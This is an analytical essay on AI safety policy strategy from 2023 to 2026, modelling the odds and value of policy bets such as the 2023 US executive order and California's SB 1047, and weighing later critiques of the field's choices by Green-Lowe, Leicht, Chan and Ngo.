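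If 2023 was at the 98th percentile, it was about 2.05 standard deviations above average on a bell curve. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between the two years, the best forecast for 2024 would be 1.03 standard deviations above average, or roughly the 85th percentile. That is still a good year, but it would feel like a setback after 2023. If 2023 was only at the 60th percentile, as Martin thought, the forecast for 2024 falls only slightly, to about the 55th.

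These percentiles describe people's expectations, though, and an outcome can be surprising because the expectations were wrong. If the pessimists had simply misjudged governments, they should have raised their estimate of an average year and expected less of a decline. Ngo and Martin leaned towards this explanation. We can't tell from one year how much of the surprise came from misjudgement and how much from luck, but unless luck played no part, some decline was likely whatever strategy the advocates chose.

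The timing of the shift makes this more important. MIRI turned to policy partly because the public had reacted better than its leaders expected, and 80,000 Hours cited governments' new willingness to act. People who join a field because it has just had an exceptional year will, on average, find the following years disappointing. A critic who measures the strategy's losses from the 2023 peak will therefore exaggerate what the strategy got wrong. The same reasoning suggests some recovery after an unusually bad start to 2025, but it cannot explain why a particular order was revoked, because regression predicts only a return towards the average.

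### The chance that everything fails together

Suppose an organisation makes five policy bets, each with an even chance of failing. If the bets are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3%. If they are fully linked, so that they all fail or all succeed, the chance is 50%. In both cases the organisation should expect to lose two and a half bets on average, but linkage makes both total failure and total success more likely.

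Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is an even chance that the political climate turns hostile. Each bet then has an 80% chance of failing in a hostile climate and a 20% chance in a friendly one, and the climate is the only thing the bets share. Each bet still fails half the time overall, but the chance that all five fail is now:

0.5 × 0.8⁵ + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 16%

An organisation that needs at least one policy to survive would have a 97% chance of success if the bets were independent, 84% if they were partly linked, as these are, and 50% if they were fully linked. Someone who judged the odds of each bet correctly but treated the bets as independent could still badly underestimate the chance of losing them all.

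### One election, several lobbies and a change of mood

The American federal bets were closely linked. The reporting requirement was part of the 2023 order, so Trump ended both with one signature. His administration also took control of the institute and left its staff out of the delegation to the Paris summit. An advocate could have seen this link in October 2023, because all these policies depended on the president. But the institute did not end with the order, so the trader who expected it to had overestimated the link.

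Governor Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 five weeks before the election, so the election cannot explain the veto. Industry opposition is a better explanation. Linklaters' *A delicate balance* notes that Silicon Valley and senior figures in Newsom's own party strongly opposed the bill. But Newsom signed 17 other AI bills that season, on subjects such as deepfakes and watermarking, so he had not turned against AI regulation in general.

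Companies also opposed strict rules in Europe, where Mistral's prospects helped change France's position. But Mistral and the large Californian firms lobbied different governments over different laws, so a defeat by one did not make a defeat by the other inevitable. Lobbying also explains less about the 2023 order, which placed few requirements on private companies and which Trump first attacked on free-speech grounds.

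The order and the Californian bill did share a weakness, which was that both used the amount of computation behind a model to decide which developers they covered. In his veto message, quoted in the comments on Manifold's *Will California AI regulation bill SB 1047 become law this session?*, Newsom objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Several of the bill's supporters thought this was a pretext. Even so, the same objection can be used against computation thresholds in other laws.

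A general change of mood is the hardest link to test. ChatGPT had helped to create an opening for all of these policies, so they were all at risk if the alarm faded, and Berger saw less appetite for safety policy in 2024. But anyone can blame a run of losses on a change of mood afterwards, so the explanation is useful only if it also fits the policies that survived.

Several of them don't fit it well. Britain's institute set out in 2023 to test for abilities that could lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving human operators. It kept testing models after the government changed hands and the institute changed its name, although Britain, like the United States, declined to sign the Paris statement. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models over the objections of three large member states, and California passed its safety law in the first year of Trump's second term.

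Some bets may have offset one another. After the election, Center for AI Policy's *The AI Safety Landscape Under a New Donald Trump Administration* predicted that federal oversight would be minimal and that states, international bodies and companies would handle safety if anyone did. If federal inaction gave California's legislators another reason to act, then the failure of the federal bets made state legislation more likely. The 2025 law is consistent with this, but one law isn't enough to establish it.

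The evidence suggests that one group of federal bets was tightly linked and that several other bets were linked more weakly. As a rough calculation, if we count three of the five imaginary bets as one, because they depend on the same election, and treat the other two as independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, about four times the figure for five independent bets. A critic counting failures should likewise count the revocation of the order and the end of the reporting requirement as one failure, and the veto of SB 1047 as another.

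## Whether the bets were worth making at those odds

A bet that will probably lose can still be worth making if winning would achieve a great deal or losing would do little harm. The odds of reversal are therefore only part of the case for or against the 2023 strategy. It also matters what a policy would achieve if it lasted, what it would leave behind if it didn't, how much opposition the campaign would provoke, and what the same people and money could have done in technical alignment research.

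### The break-even probability

Let q be the chance of reversal. In a made-up example, a policy is worth 10 units if it lasts. If a new government reverses it, it is still worth 3, because it has already produced some trained staff, test methods and information. The campaign for it also provokes a backlash that costs 1 unit either way. The expected value of the bet is then:

(1 − q) × 10 + q × 3 − 1 = 9 − 7q

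If the same people and money would have produced technical research worth 4 units, the policy bet is better when 9 − 7q is more than 4, so the chance of reversal, q, must be below 5/7, or about 71%. At a 60% chance of reversal, the organisation will probably lose the policy, but the bet should still go ahead because it is worth 4.8 units.

If the backlash does 4 units of harm instead of 1, the expected value drops to 6 − 7q, and the bet is worth making only if q is below 2/7, or about 29%. Two people who agree on the odds of reversal can therefore reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much harm the backlash does.

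More generally, let L be the value of a policy that lasts, R its residual value after a reversal, B the cost of the backlash and T the value of the technical research. The break-even chance of reversal is:

q* = (L − B − T) / (L − R)

The table keeps L at 10 and T at 4, and gives the break-even chance for different values of R and B.

| Residual value (R) | Backlash costs 1 | Backlash costs 2 | Backlash costs 4 |
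|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 71% | 57% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 80% | 40% |

The chance that a president would revoke the 2023 order was about 26% in October 2023, 44% that December and 55% the following June. The bet is worth making in eight of the table's nine cells at 26%, in five at 44% and in four at 55%. The later figures apply only to new commitments, since nobody could take back work already done.

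Uncertainty about the backlash matters more than uncertainty about the election. Moving q from 15% to 40%, its whole defensible range for October 2023, changes the value of the bet by 1.75 units when residual value (R) is 3. Moving the backlash cost from 1 to 4 changes it by 3 units. Residual value matters more as reversal becomes more likely. Raising R from 0 to 5 adds 1.3 units at a 26% chance of reversal and 2.75 at 55%.

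The example assumes the policy already exists, but a campaign for a bill has to get it passed first. If p is the chance of passage, the bet is worth p × (10 − 7q) − 1. With q at 26%, this exceeds the 4 units from research only if p is above about 61%. The threshold is somewhat lower if a failed campaign still produces something useful. In September 2024, traders gave California's SB 1047 about a one-in-four chance of becoming law. Starting a campaign at those odds would have failed this test, though the people who began drafting the bill had no such forecast.

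All the unit values are invented. Only q has even a rough estimate behind it, but there is some evidence from 2023 and 2024 about whether the other terms were large or small.

### What a lasting policy would have added

L should count only what would not have happened without the policy. *How long do policy changes matter*, a summary of an economics paper, tracks more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly passed or rejected after 1900. A century later, just under 80% of those that passed were in force, as were just under 40% of those that were rejected, because many of these had passed at a later attempt. Winning a close vote therefore made a large and lasting difference, although about half of the surviving policies would probably have existed anyway. Effective altruist organisations had typically assumed that a victory was worth about five extra years of the policy, which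 *How long do policy changes matter* argues is too low by more than a factor of ten.

These results favour policy work in general, but they may not apply well to AI. The author's best explanation for the pattern is that people stop paying attention to an issue after the vote. Policies that could be expected to attract more interest later were less likely to last. Anyone who thought in 2023 that AI was about to become far more important should also have expected people to keep fighting over AI policy.

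If Barnett was right that substantial regulation was coming anyway, L is small for a campaign that only sped up the 2023 order, but it could be large for the few people who helped draft the order's reporting rule. If his critics were right that the successes depended on the AI safety movement, the movement can take credit for more of the 10 units.

L also depends on how hard alignment is. One of Barnett's readers found the new policies only slightly encouraging. This reader thought researchers understood AI systems so poorly that little short of a halt would help. Someone with that view might value the order at 1 unit instead of 10. But MIRI's leaders, who were similarly pessimistic about alignment, also expected little from technical research. If every value in the model shrinks in the same proportion, the break-even chance does not change, so pessimism about alignment is not by itself an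 argument against policy work.

### What technical research could have absorbed

Technical researchers could have used more money in 2023, but the visible shortage was small. That August, Linch and calebp (2023) appealed for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants for work on catastrophic risks, in *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*. The fund wanted to give out about $1 million a month and was about $4.1 million short for the next six months. Lawrence Chan, one of its guest grantmakers, wanted to fund between a third and a half of the AI safety applications he had read, and thought the fund could use another $2–3 million. By mid-September, donors and matching money from Open Philanthropy had brought in about $3.3 million, and Linch no longer considered the fund very short of money for that period.

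Grantmakers were scarcer than money. Asya Bergal chaired the fund and also worked at Open Philanthropy. In a question-and-answer session that Linch hosted in September, she wrote that only one person at Open Philanthropy was working full-time on technical safety grants. Open Philanthropy had no open application process for such research, although it funded people it found in other ways. Linch guessed that it had one or two people making alignment grants and three to six making AI governance grants.

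Other evidence suggests that the field could have grown faster with more effort. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million for technical research, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and required no previous experience of alignment. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy estimated that the supply of projects worth funding across all catastrophic risks had been growing by around 50% a year, though perhaps more slowly of late. A year later, it invited technical proposals, with at least $40 million to spend over a few months. Berger admitted that the organisation had been slow to notice that progress in AI was raising the returns to technical work. Researchers could increasingly test on real models what they could previously only predict.

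How much policy work took away from technical research depended on the resources it used. A policy grant in 2023 probably displaced little technical research that year, because the funder lacked the staff to place much more money there. But the funder could have saved the money for the larger technical programme of 2025. A senior person who could judge technical proposals was much harder to replace than money, and an hour of that person's time spent on policy took more away from technical research. Many of the people who went into policy could not have judged technical proposals or run experiments on language models.

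In the example, if T is 2 instead of 4, the policy bet is worth making at any chance of reversal below 100%. If T is 7, it is worth making only if that chance is below 29%. A T of 2 might suit a lawyer choosing a policy fellowship, and a T of 7 an experienced alignment researcher thinking of moving to Washington, but both are guesses. Nobody appears to have measured how much a year of either kind of work reduces the risk of catastrophe.

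### The cost of backlash

Leicht argued in December 2024 that campaigning for early rules had damaged the movement's later chances. Many of the dangers advocates wanted to regulate, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or make biological weapons easier to build, did not exist yet. To win support for strict rules, advocates had to describe these dangers vividly. Policy organisations usually hedged their warnings, but short meetings and press coverage left out the hedges.

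Leicht gives the example of biological weapons, a risk that some officials came to see as more urgent than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that existing models added little to the risk, advocates who had stressed it lost credibility. Leicht feared that officials would then ignore better-supported warnings. People in the field had discussed this danger since 2023.

The example soon looked weaker. Berger noted in March 2025 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said the previous month that their models were approaching risk thresholds for helping to design biological weapons. The warnings had been early, and officials who dismissed them as false were wrong. Even so, advocates can lose credibility between a warning and the evidence for it, and Leicht was describing such a period.

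Early rules also give companies new paperwork at once, while the benefit is preventing a disaster that may never happen, so hardly anyone's life visibly improves. Campaigns for such rules also help opponents to organise. In California, open-source supporters in universities and newer companies mostly kept opposing SB 1047 even after its sponsors made substantial concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew one another and which arguments worked. Leicht also doubted that two years of advocacy had done much to raise the chance of comprehensive safety legislation by 2028.

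A fair calculation would count against the advocates only the opposition they caused. Berger wondered whether safety advocates had overstepped, but could not say how much of the backlash was inevitable. Some of it might have appeared anyway, because companies had more money at stake each year and the public had seen no large harm from AI. Suppose the opposition did 4 units of harm in all, but three-quarters of it would have appeared without the advocates. Then B is 1, and the break-even chance of reversal is 71% instead of 29%. The verdict can therefore depend on how much of the opposition the advocates caused, and there are no good data on that. The referendum research found only slight signs of backlash, but it covered later votes on the same policy, whereas Leicht was worried about the next proposal.

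Advocates could have foreseen some of this opposition in 2023. That November, a reader of Barnett's essay expected lobbying against regulation to intensify and concluded that the movement would need even more advocates. But even Berger underestimated the countermovement. A reasonable value for B in October 2023 was therefore well above zero, but probably lower than what a critic would choose after the Paris summit.

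### Acting in 2023 or waiting

Leicht asked whether AI safety policy had "jumped the gun", and answered that it depended on the advocates' aim. If they believed 2023 was their only chance to get the regulation that would eventually be necessary, they were not too early and should if anything have pushed harder, because the measures they got were not binding or durable enough. If they wanted a strong position for later opportunities, they probably did go too far, because they antagonised people they would need again and got rules too weak to solve the problem.

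For the second aim, Leicht thought they should have concentrated on building, funding and protecting institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which had met much less resistance than binding rules. The institutes could develop expertise and win trust while the risks were still uncertain, so officials would take their advice seriously when the next opportunity came.

An advocate's choice of aim should depend on evidence about the chance, w, that another opportunity would come in time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a push for binding rules in 2023 would achieve 2 units more straight away than building institutions would, but the fight would take 5 units off the value of any later opportunity. The push is better if 5w is less than 2, or w is below 40%. Political goodwill was therefore worth saving for someone confident of a second chance, but not for someone who thought there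 would be none.

Forecasts of AI progress are evidence about w. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. There would be six more presidential elections before 2047, which suggests plenty of later opportunities, but only one before 2027. The 13-year shift was also a reason to distrust any distant date. Machines could also do catastrophic harm well before they outperformed people at everything.

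Advocates also disagreed about whether governments would be willing to listen, even if there was still time to act. A contributor to *Widening Overton Window*, a forum discussion from spring 2023, saw an opening for real conversation about AI but thought it "may not last". Barnett expected governments to become stricter as AI became a larger part of people's lives, which would make w high. In October 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged governments to act within eighteen months because the window for preventing harm was "closing fast". The company also warned that delay could lead to hasty rules that hindered progress without preventing much harm.

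Advocates had only one chance to introduce politicians to AI, which was a good reason to enter policy early, whatever one thinks of binding rules. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* (Leicht, February 2025) explains that politicians in 2023 knew they didn't understand AI and were glad of expert help. Advocates could explain the technology and its dangers together, and Britain's institute and summit came out of such meetings with Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. By 2025 politicians thought they understood AI, and treated the same experts as lobbyists with a known position.

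The case for waiting is that too little is known about AI to regulate it well. In the February 2023 essay *How major governments can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky, who was still co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was nervous about most kinds of government involvement. Governments find it harder than companies to get rid of rules that no longer make sense, so Karnofsky wanted them to keep their options open, train knowledgeable staff and gather intelligence on other countries' AI. Dean Ball, a co-author of Trump's AI Action Plan, later made a similar argument in an interview with the podcast host Wiblin. Ball thought that people did not yet understand the technology or its economics well enough to govern it, and that premature rules could commit the law to addressing the wrong problem.

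This objection applies to L, which the example set at 10 on the assumption that a lasting policy is a good one. If a lasting rule has a 30% chance of turning out badly and doing 5 units of harm, L is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5, or 5.5. If backlash does 1 unit of harm, the bet is then worth making only if the chance of reversal is below 20%. Reversal would even be welcome in some of the cases where the rule turns out badly. The objection is strongest against detailed permanent legislation and weaker against an order that a president could amend.

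In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, looked back on the same problem. He described it as a Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It feared that early legislation would create useless paperwork and miss the real dangers, so it decided to support disclosure rules first and stricter ones once the risks were clearer. Amodei wrote with hindsight, and Anthropic would have had to obey the stricter rules, but the October 2024 statement shows that the company already favoured narrow regulation.

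Others thought the risks were serious enough to justify regulating before harm appeared. A January 2024 article in Lawfare made this case for rules aimed only at the most advanced models. Waiting for visible harm works best if harms grow gradually and each one prompts a response, as the Three Mile Island accident did for nuclear power. Leicht conceded in the December essay that the case for waiting is less persuasive if dangers arrive in sudden jumps. Two months later, Leicht added that AI might go well until it went very badly, and that the first serious accident might already be a catastrophe.

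*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, proposes a middle course between these positions. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but start building the ability to regulate immediately, because institutions take a long time to develop. Winter and Bullock recommend reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and the capacity to test models before release. They expect such measures to cost taxpayers money but place only a negligible burden on companies.

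Much of the 2023 order fits this description, since it gave officials no power to block a model, and the American institute was the kind of body Leicht wanted. The argument against premature binding rules therefore counts more against SB 1047 and parts of the EU's AI Act than against the order. But the order's history also suggests that modest measures are not safe from reversal. Leicht's remedy was to protect the institutions further by writing them into law and keeping them away from more controversial policies, which in the United States would have required a willing Congress.

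### Entering policy work, and how much of it to do

A critic can accept that some people should have gone into policy in 2023 and still think that too many did, or that they worked on the wrong things. In a final made-up example, a funder has ten teams. The first team to enter policy work would achieve 9 units, the second 8, the third 7, and so on, because the best openings go first. Each team would achieve 4 units in technical research. The funder should send five teams into policy, and a sixth would do equally well in either field. If a higher chance of reversal takes 3 units off the value of every policy team, the funder should send two, and a third would do equally well in either field. The funder should therefore send fewer teams when the odds are worse, but the odds would have to get much worse before it should send none.

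The case for the first few teams was strong in 2023 because governments were about to spend far more on AI safety than the whole field did, few officials understood the subject, and lack of money was not the main constraint on technical research. That case holds even if the chance of losing the order was at the top of its range. The case for the last team is much weaker, because its value depends on how quickly returns fell as teams were added, and no figures exist for that. MIRI also needed a better argument than GovAI, because it moved policy and communications ahead of research, while GovAI only had to decide how fast to grow.

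A team's choice of work affects how much backlash it risks and what value remains if the policy fails, and these can matter more than the odds. A team that trained civil servants to test models risked little backlash, and its trainees would keep their skills if the order were revoked. A team campaigning for a contested bill risked more opposition and might have had less to show for its work if the bill failed, though the bill might have achieved much more if it passed. A funder who decided in June 2024 that such campaigns were no longer worthwhile could have moved the next hire to training or technical research and still have been right to enter policy the year before.

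## Charges of strategic error, tested against what was known

Since 2025, several people who worked on AI policy or close to it have published accounts of where they think the field went wrong. Their complaints pull in different directions. Some think advocates tied themselves too closely to a Democratic president, while others point out that they never won over the Democratic Party. Some think advocates asked for too much in 2023, and others think they asked for too little. Nearly all of these critics wrote after the losses, so it is worth checking their charges against what people could have known when they made their choices. Four questions help:

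1. Was the warning sign visible at the time?
2. Did anyone say so at the time?
3. Was a better option open?
4. Would that option plausibly have changed the result?

A choice was a strategic error if the answers to the first and third questions are yes. The fourth question tests how much the error mattered, since choosing the worse of two plans makes little difference if both would have failed. The second guards against hindsight bias, because a warning from 2023 shows that someone could see the problem without knowing the result. A charge without such a warning is weaker but may still be right, since lobbyists rarely publish doubts about their own campaigns. A single warning is only weak evidence, because almost every plan has a critic.

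A charge is strong if the answer to all four questions is yes. It is moderate if a better option was available but might not have changed much, or was available only to some of the people accused. It is weak if nobody could realistically have done better.

### An order without Republican support

Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that drafted model legislation and promoted it in Congress. In 2025 he argued that pushing for the 2023 executive order had been careless, because only one party supported it. His rule was to endorse a bill only if it had sponsors from both parties. He thinks advocates have to accept it when legislators refuse to act, because appealing to the president instead turns legislators against later proposals.

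He also thought the order could do little by itself, since a company could report that its model seemed dangerous and then release it anyway. On this view, most of the order's value lay in the laws that might follow it. Those laws would need votes in Congress, so an order that annoyed Republicans could do more harm than good. Someone who disagreed replied that having to report a danger gives a company a strong reason to reduce it, and that the order had made safety testing more visible.

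There is some evidence that the order did annoy Republicans. In December 2024, Axios (2024) reported that the Future of AI Innovation Act, a bill to give the American safety institute (AISI) a basis in law, had support from both parties and from industry. But Senator Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, saw it as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. He had proposed replacing the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything similar, and he and a few other Republican senators kept AI measures out of must-pass bills. Cruz might have opposed the bill even without the order, but he did link the two.

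Before Biden signed the order, nobody seems to have warned in print that it would make AI safety a partisan issue. The earliest dated warnings about the order's future, Trump's promise and the article by Turner Lee and Malamud, came in the three months after the signing. Green-Lowe did not publish his own advice on winning sponsors from both parties until 2025.

Whether advocates had a better option depends on what Congress would have passed. By February 2024, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024), AI legislation had stalled despite a year of forums and proposals. House leaders of both parties responded by setting up a task force to write a report. That June, Axios (2024) reported that House Republican leaders and committee chairs opposed both the order and the Senate's plan for legislation, and would not support bills that created agencies,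 required licences, funded research or burdened new developers. The task force's Republican chair, Jay Obernolte, was more hopeful, telling Fox News that AI had been "a remarkably bipartisan issue" and that Congress could still pass a short list of basic bills that year.

A law requiring companies to report on their models was probably out of reach because it would have had to get past those House leaders. A law to make AISI permanent was much closer to passing. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, a revised version of a bill from Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Todd Young, kept the standards and testing tools voluntary, which made it easier for Republicans to accept. The House had its own version. After the election, NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* found members of both parties hopeful, especially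 Republicans.

They had little time, however. On 12 November, Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left in the year and called the larger bipartisan ambitions "all but dead", because Republicans could wait until they controlled Congress. The two versions of the institute bill still differed on basic points. The Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024), from the same month, shows that the House bill put a named Commerce Department official in charge of setting up the institute, while the Senate text gave the job to "the Director" without defining who that was. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had been negotiating a package of AI measures, but Axios (2024) reported in early December that the deal had fallen through. Congress did pass some AI provisions that month in the annual defence bill. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill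 with AI Provisions* (2024) calls them the first and probably the only ones from that Congress, and they mostly directed defence agencies to start pilot programmes.

If an executive order and a statute with the same contents were equally useful while they lasted, the White House was ready to sign the order, and nobody could repeal the statute, an advocate who could pursue only one should have chosen the statute only if it was at least as likely to pass as the order was to survive. The evidence of October 2023 fitted a 26% chance of revocation, so the statute would have needed at least a 74% chance of passing. After Trump's promise, that threshold fell to about 56%. The record of Congress in 2023 and 2024 suggests that a reporting law's chance of passing was far below both figures.

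Advocates could work on both, and some did. Encode, an advocacy group, said after the election that it had spent the whole year working with lawmakers on a federal AI package. The fairest version of the charge is therefore that advocates put too little effort into Republican offices. They probably had a chance of persuading those offices. In *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, Dean Ball argued that Trump and his party were far better placed than the Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Green-Lowe likewise found Republican staff open to reducing catastrophic risks even in 2025.

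More Republican support might have saved the institute bill, since so few senators blocked it. But passing the bill would have changed less than it seems, because the institute survived under a new name without a statute. The reporting rule would probably still have ended in January 2025. A narrower order, limited to testing and security, might have drawn less opposition, but the White House wrote the order and had its own reasons for including the rest. The charge is weak against people who supported the order in October 2023, and moderate against those who heard Trump's promise and still made little effort to win Republican support in 2024.

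### Three researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe's other complaint is that the field had too many people writing about policy and too few talking to politicians. To measure this, he used the websites of organisations working on AI governance in the United States, and some LinkedIn data, to sort their staff by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He split managers and support staff according to the work they supported. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

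The ratio depends on whom he left out. He excluded the ten people at his own organisation, whom he expected to lose their jobs soon because most of the main AI safety funders had refused to support it. Counting all ten as advocates lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He also excluded British organisations, and adding the 64 research posts at the three he mentioned raises it to about 4.8. Researchers sometimes talk to officials too. If each spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and was half as effective at it as a professional, the ratio would be about 2.8.

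Any of these figures supports his claim that researchers outnumbered advocates, but he did not publish the list, so others can't easily check how he sorted borderline cases. He made the count in 2025, and the balance may have been different in 2023. He also had an obvious interest in the result, because he directed a group that had failed to win grants for advocacy.

An imbalance is a mistake only if moving some researchers into advocacy would have achieved more. Green-Lowe argues that it would, because governance research mostly works by making advocates more effective. A full-time surveyor makes sense for a crew of a thousand builders, but a crew of two needs a third builder more. A typical paper also changes nothing unless someone turns its idea into a draft bill and persuades a politician to take it up, and the politician then gets it passed.

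His own meetings gave him reason to think that politicians needed basic facts more than new ideas. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later he met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't simply read how a language model reaches its answers.

The best counterargument is that advocates may have had no workable policies to propose. *Position*, a June 2024 paper, argued that governments urgently needed more technical research to put current regulatory proposals into effect, and closer contact between researchers and officials. A law that requires safety tests is not much use if nobody knows how to run a reliable one. One of Green-Lowe's readers added that a field should produce many more policy ideas than draft bills, because some promising ideas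 turn out to be harmful or impractical. The builders in his example already know what they are building, whereas much of AI policy was still undecided.

People could see at the time that safety advocates were outnumbered. Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior European Commission officials in 2023: 84 with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. One of Barnett's readers had already reached Green-Lowe's conclusion in November 2023, and 80,000 Hours came close to it in August 2024.

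Funders could have paid for more advocates without greatly changing their plans. This might have helped with the institute bill and possibly with SB 1047, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped Trump from revoking the 2023 order, so the charge is moderate. It is also in tension with the broader complaint that too many people went into policy, because Green-Lowe argues that too few of them did the policy work that reaches politicians.

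### A movement without voters or a party

In February 2025, Leicht argued that safety advocates had persuaded many leaders without gaining lasting influence over them. A politician who has heard a good argument still has to decide whether to spend time and goodwill on it. Leicht described three things that might lead a politician to do so, and thought the safety movement had none of them.

One charge concerns weak public demand for AI safety. Most people tell pollsters they support safety rules, but hardly anyone names AI safety when asked which issues matter most to them. Opponents of regulation could connect their case to things voters already cared about, such as economic growth and American power. Leicht traced the weakness to effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety grew, because it decided early on to win over elites instead of the general public.

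A policy can also last because a party has adopted it. The policy then gets another chance whenever that party returns to power, and opponents rarely manage to undo everything in between. The safety movement's ties to the Democrats hurt it when they lost, but were too weak for the party to fight for it. Leicht noted that no prominent Democrat had campaigned on AI regulation and that the party did little to defend the American institute in early 2025.

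A policy can also pass with votes from both parties if few people are paying attention, which commentators call "Secret Congress". This works best for measures that carry little political risk, and Leicht thought much of the safety agenda was too risky. Any measure that might slow American companies gave one party a reason to publicize and attack it.

The elite strategy did produce the British institute and the Bletchley summit within a year of ChatGPT's release. A public campaign would probably have taken longer, because persuading voters is slow. In a study of doorstep conversations, Broockman and Kalla found that ten minutes of careful personal discussion moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 53rd. Leicht also admitted that the movement's few attempts to reach the public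 had either backfired or come from people on its fringe.

Leicht's complaint about parties is also hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's. If advocates had persuaded the Democrats to campaign on AI safety in 2024, Republicans would have had even more reason to oppose it. A critic can fault advocates for not winning over one party or for not courting both, but advocates could not have fully pursued the two strategies together, so it would be unfair to count these as separate errors.

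Polls of voters' priorities already showed the lack of public demand in 2023. Durland's doubts about political talk came close to identifying the problem that November. MIRI made public communication a top priority a few months later, so at least one organisation had noticed the problem and tried to address it. Others could have started then too, while alarm about ChatGPT was still fresh. Such a campaign would have been preparation for 2026 or 2028, and would probably not have changed what Trump did on his first day. The charge has moderate strength as a criticism of long-term planning, but it explains little about the losses of early 2025.

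### Company promises and the pull of one company

In *Have we already lost?* (April 2026), Lawrence Chan, a former guest grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, describes a plan he had believed in two years earlier. The first step was to buy time, mainly through voluntary promises by AI companies. Researchers would then use fairly capable AI systems to speed up safety work and turn the results into technical and political solutions. The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that companies and governments might agree to stop if tests showed a serious danger.

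Under these promises, called responsible scaling policies, a company would say in advance which dangerous abilities it would test for and commit to pausing if it found them before it had adequate safeguards. Chan had helped propose the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. These policies went further than the promises companies had made to the White House that July, but they too relied on each company to enforce its own rules.

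Chan now thinks the original vision is unlikely to work. In the second part of *Have we already lost?* (2026), he writes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted weaker policies than Anthropic's, and that many other companies never mentioned withdrawing a model. He thought Elon Musk's xAI had plausibly already broken its own policy. Anthropic had since made its policy substantially less strict than the one Chan and his colleagues had outlined. Companies find it hardest to keep a promise to stop when rivals are catching up, which is also when the promise matters most.

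He also worried about how many safety researchers had gone to work for Anthropic. Weighting people by skill, he estimated that the company employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and more than half of it by 2026. If Anthropic misjudged a risk, or let commercial pressure sway it, fewer capable people would be outside the company to object. Several readers thought he was exaggerating. One said the claim was false for governance and public communication, though plausible for technical work. Another pointed out that technical researchers had good reason to join a large company, because many of the behaviours they wanted to study don't appear in small models.

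A parallel debate in 2026 showed how rough these estimates are. One critic of scaling policies estimated that Anthropic had almost half of safety talent and said that the company had built most of its safety work around its scaling policy. When a defender of the policies objected, the critic agreed that "most" was an overstatement and lowered the figure to about 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, made a similar complaint in August 2026 about an earlier period. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he recalls rereading a criticism of OpenAI from before ChatGPT and discovering that he had strongly downvoted it on the forum where it appeared. He thinks he did so because he feared alienating the company, and he was horrified by how "sycophantic" he had been. He believes many people now trust Anthropic in the same way.

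Chan and Ngo both criticise themselves, which makes their accounts more believable than an attack on a rival. Chan says the failure of the governance plans reflects poorly on how naive he was in 2024. But hindsight bias can distort self-criticism too. Ngo's vote is better evidence than a memory because it was recorded at the time, although his explanation for it still relies on memory.

By the middle of 2024, public reports gave clear reason to doubt that companies would keep expensive promises without legal pressure. According to the headline of a 2024 report by the journalist Jeremy Kahn, OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to work on the most dangerous kind of AI but never delivered it. Gwern's *'AI safety' tag* lists that report, along with coverage of departures from the OpenAI team that was meant to use the computing power.

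It is less obvious what they should have done instead. At the time, they could get promises but not laws. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that voluntary action is an easy choice and that governments will also have to act, but carefully, because regulation often backfires. One of Ngo's critics wrote that trusting Anthropic too much would have been a mistake if there had been another plan, but could not find one.

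The same critic suggested a better approach, in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have signed a single commitment with shared danger thresholds and an independent body to run the tests. No company would then have had to stop alone. Their actual policies had different triggers, and Google DeepMind's policy let it treat the added risk of a release as low if rivals' models were just as capable and poorly protected. A joint commitment would have needed strong outside pressure, and nobody knows whether advocates could have supplied it.

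The defender in the 2026 debate credited the promises with spreading the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards to match, and saw elements of that practice in California's 2025 law and the EU's code of practice. Another reader of Chan's essay said it described the plan of just one group, the people around the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and that others had deliberately worked on different plans.

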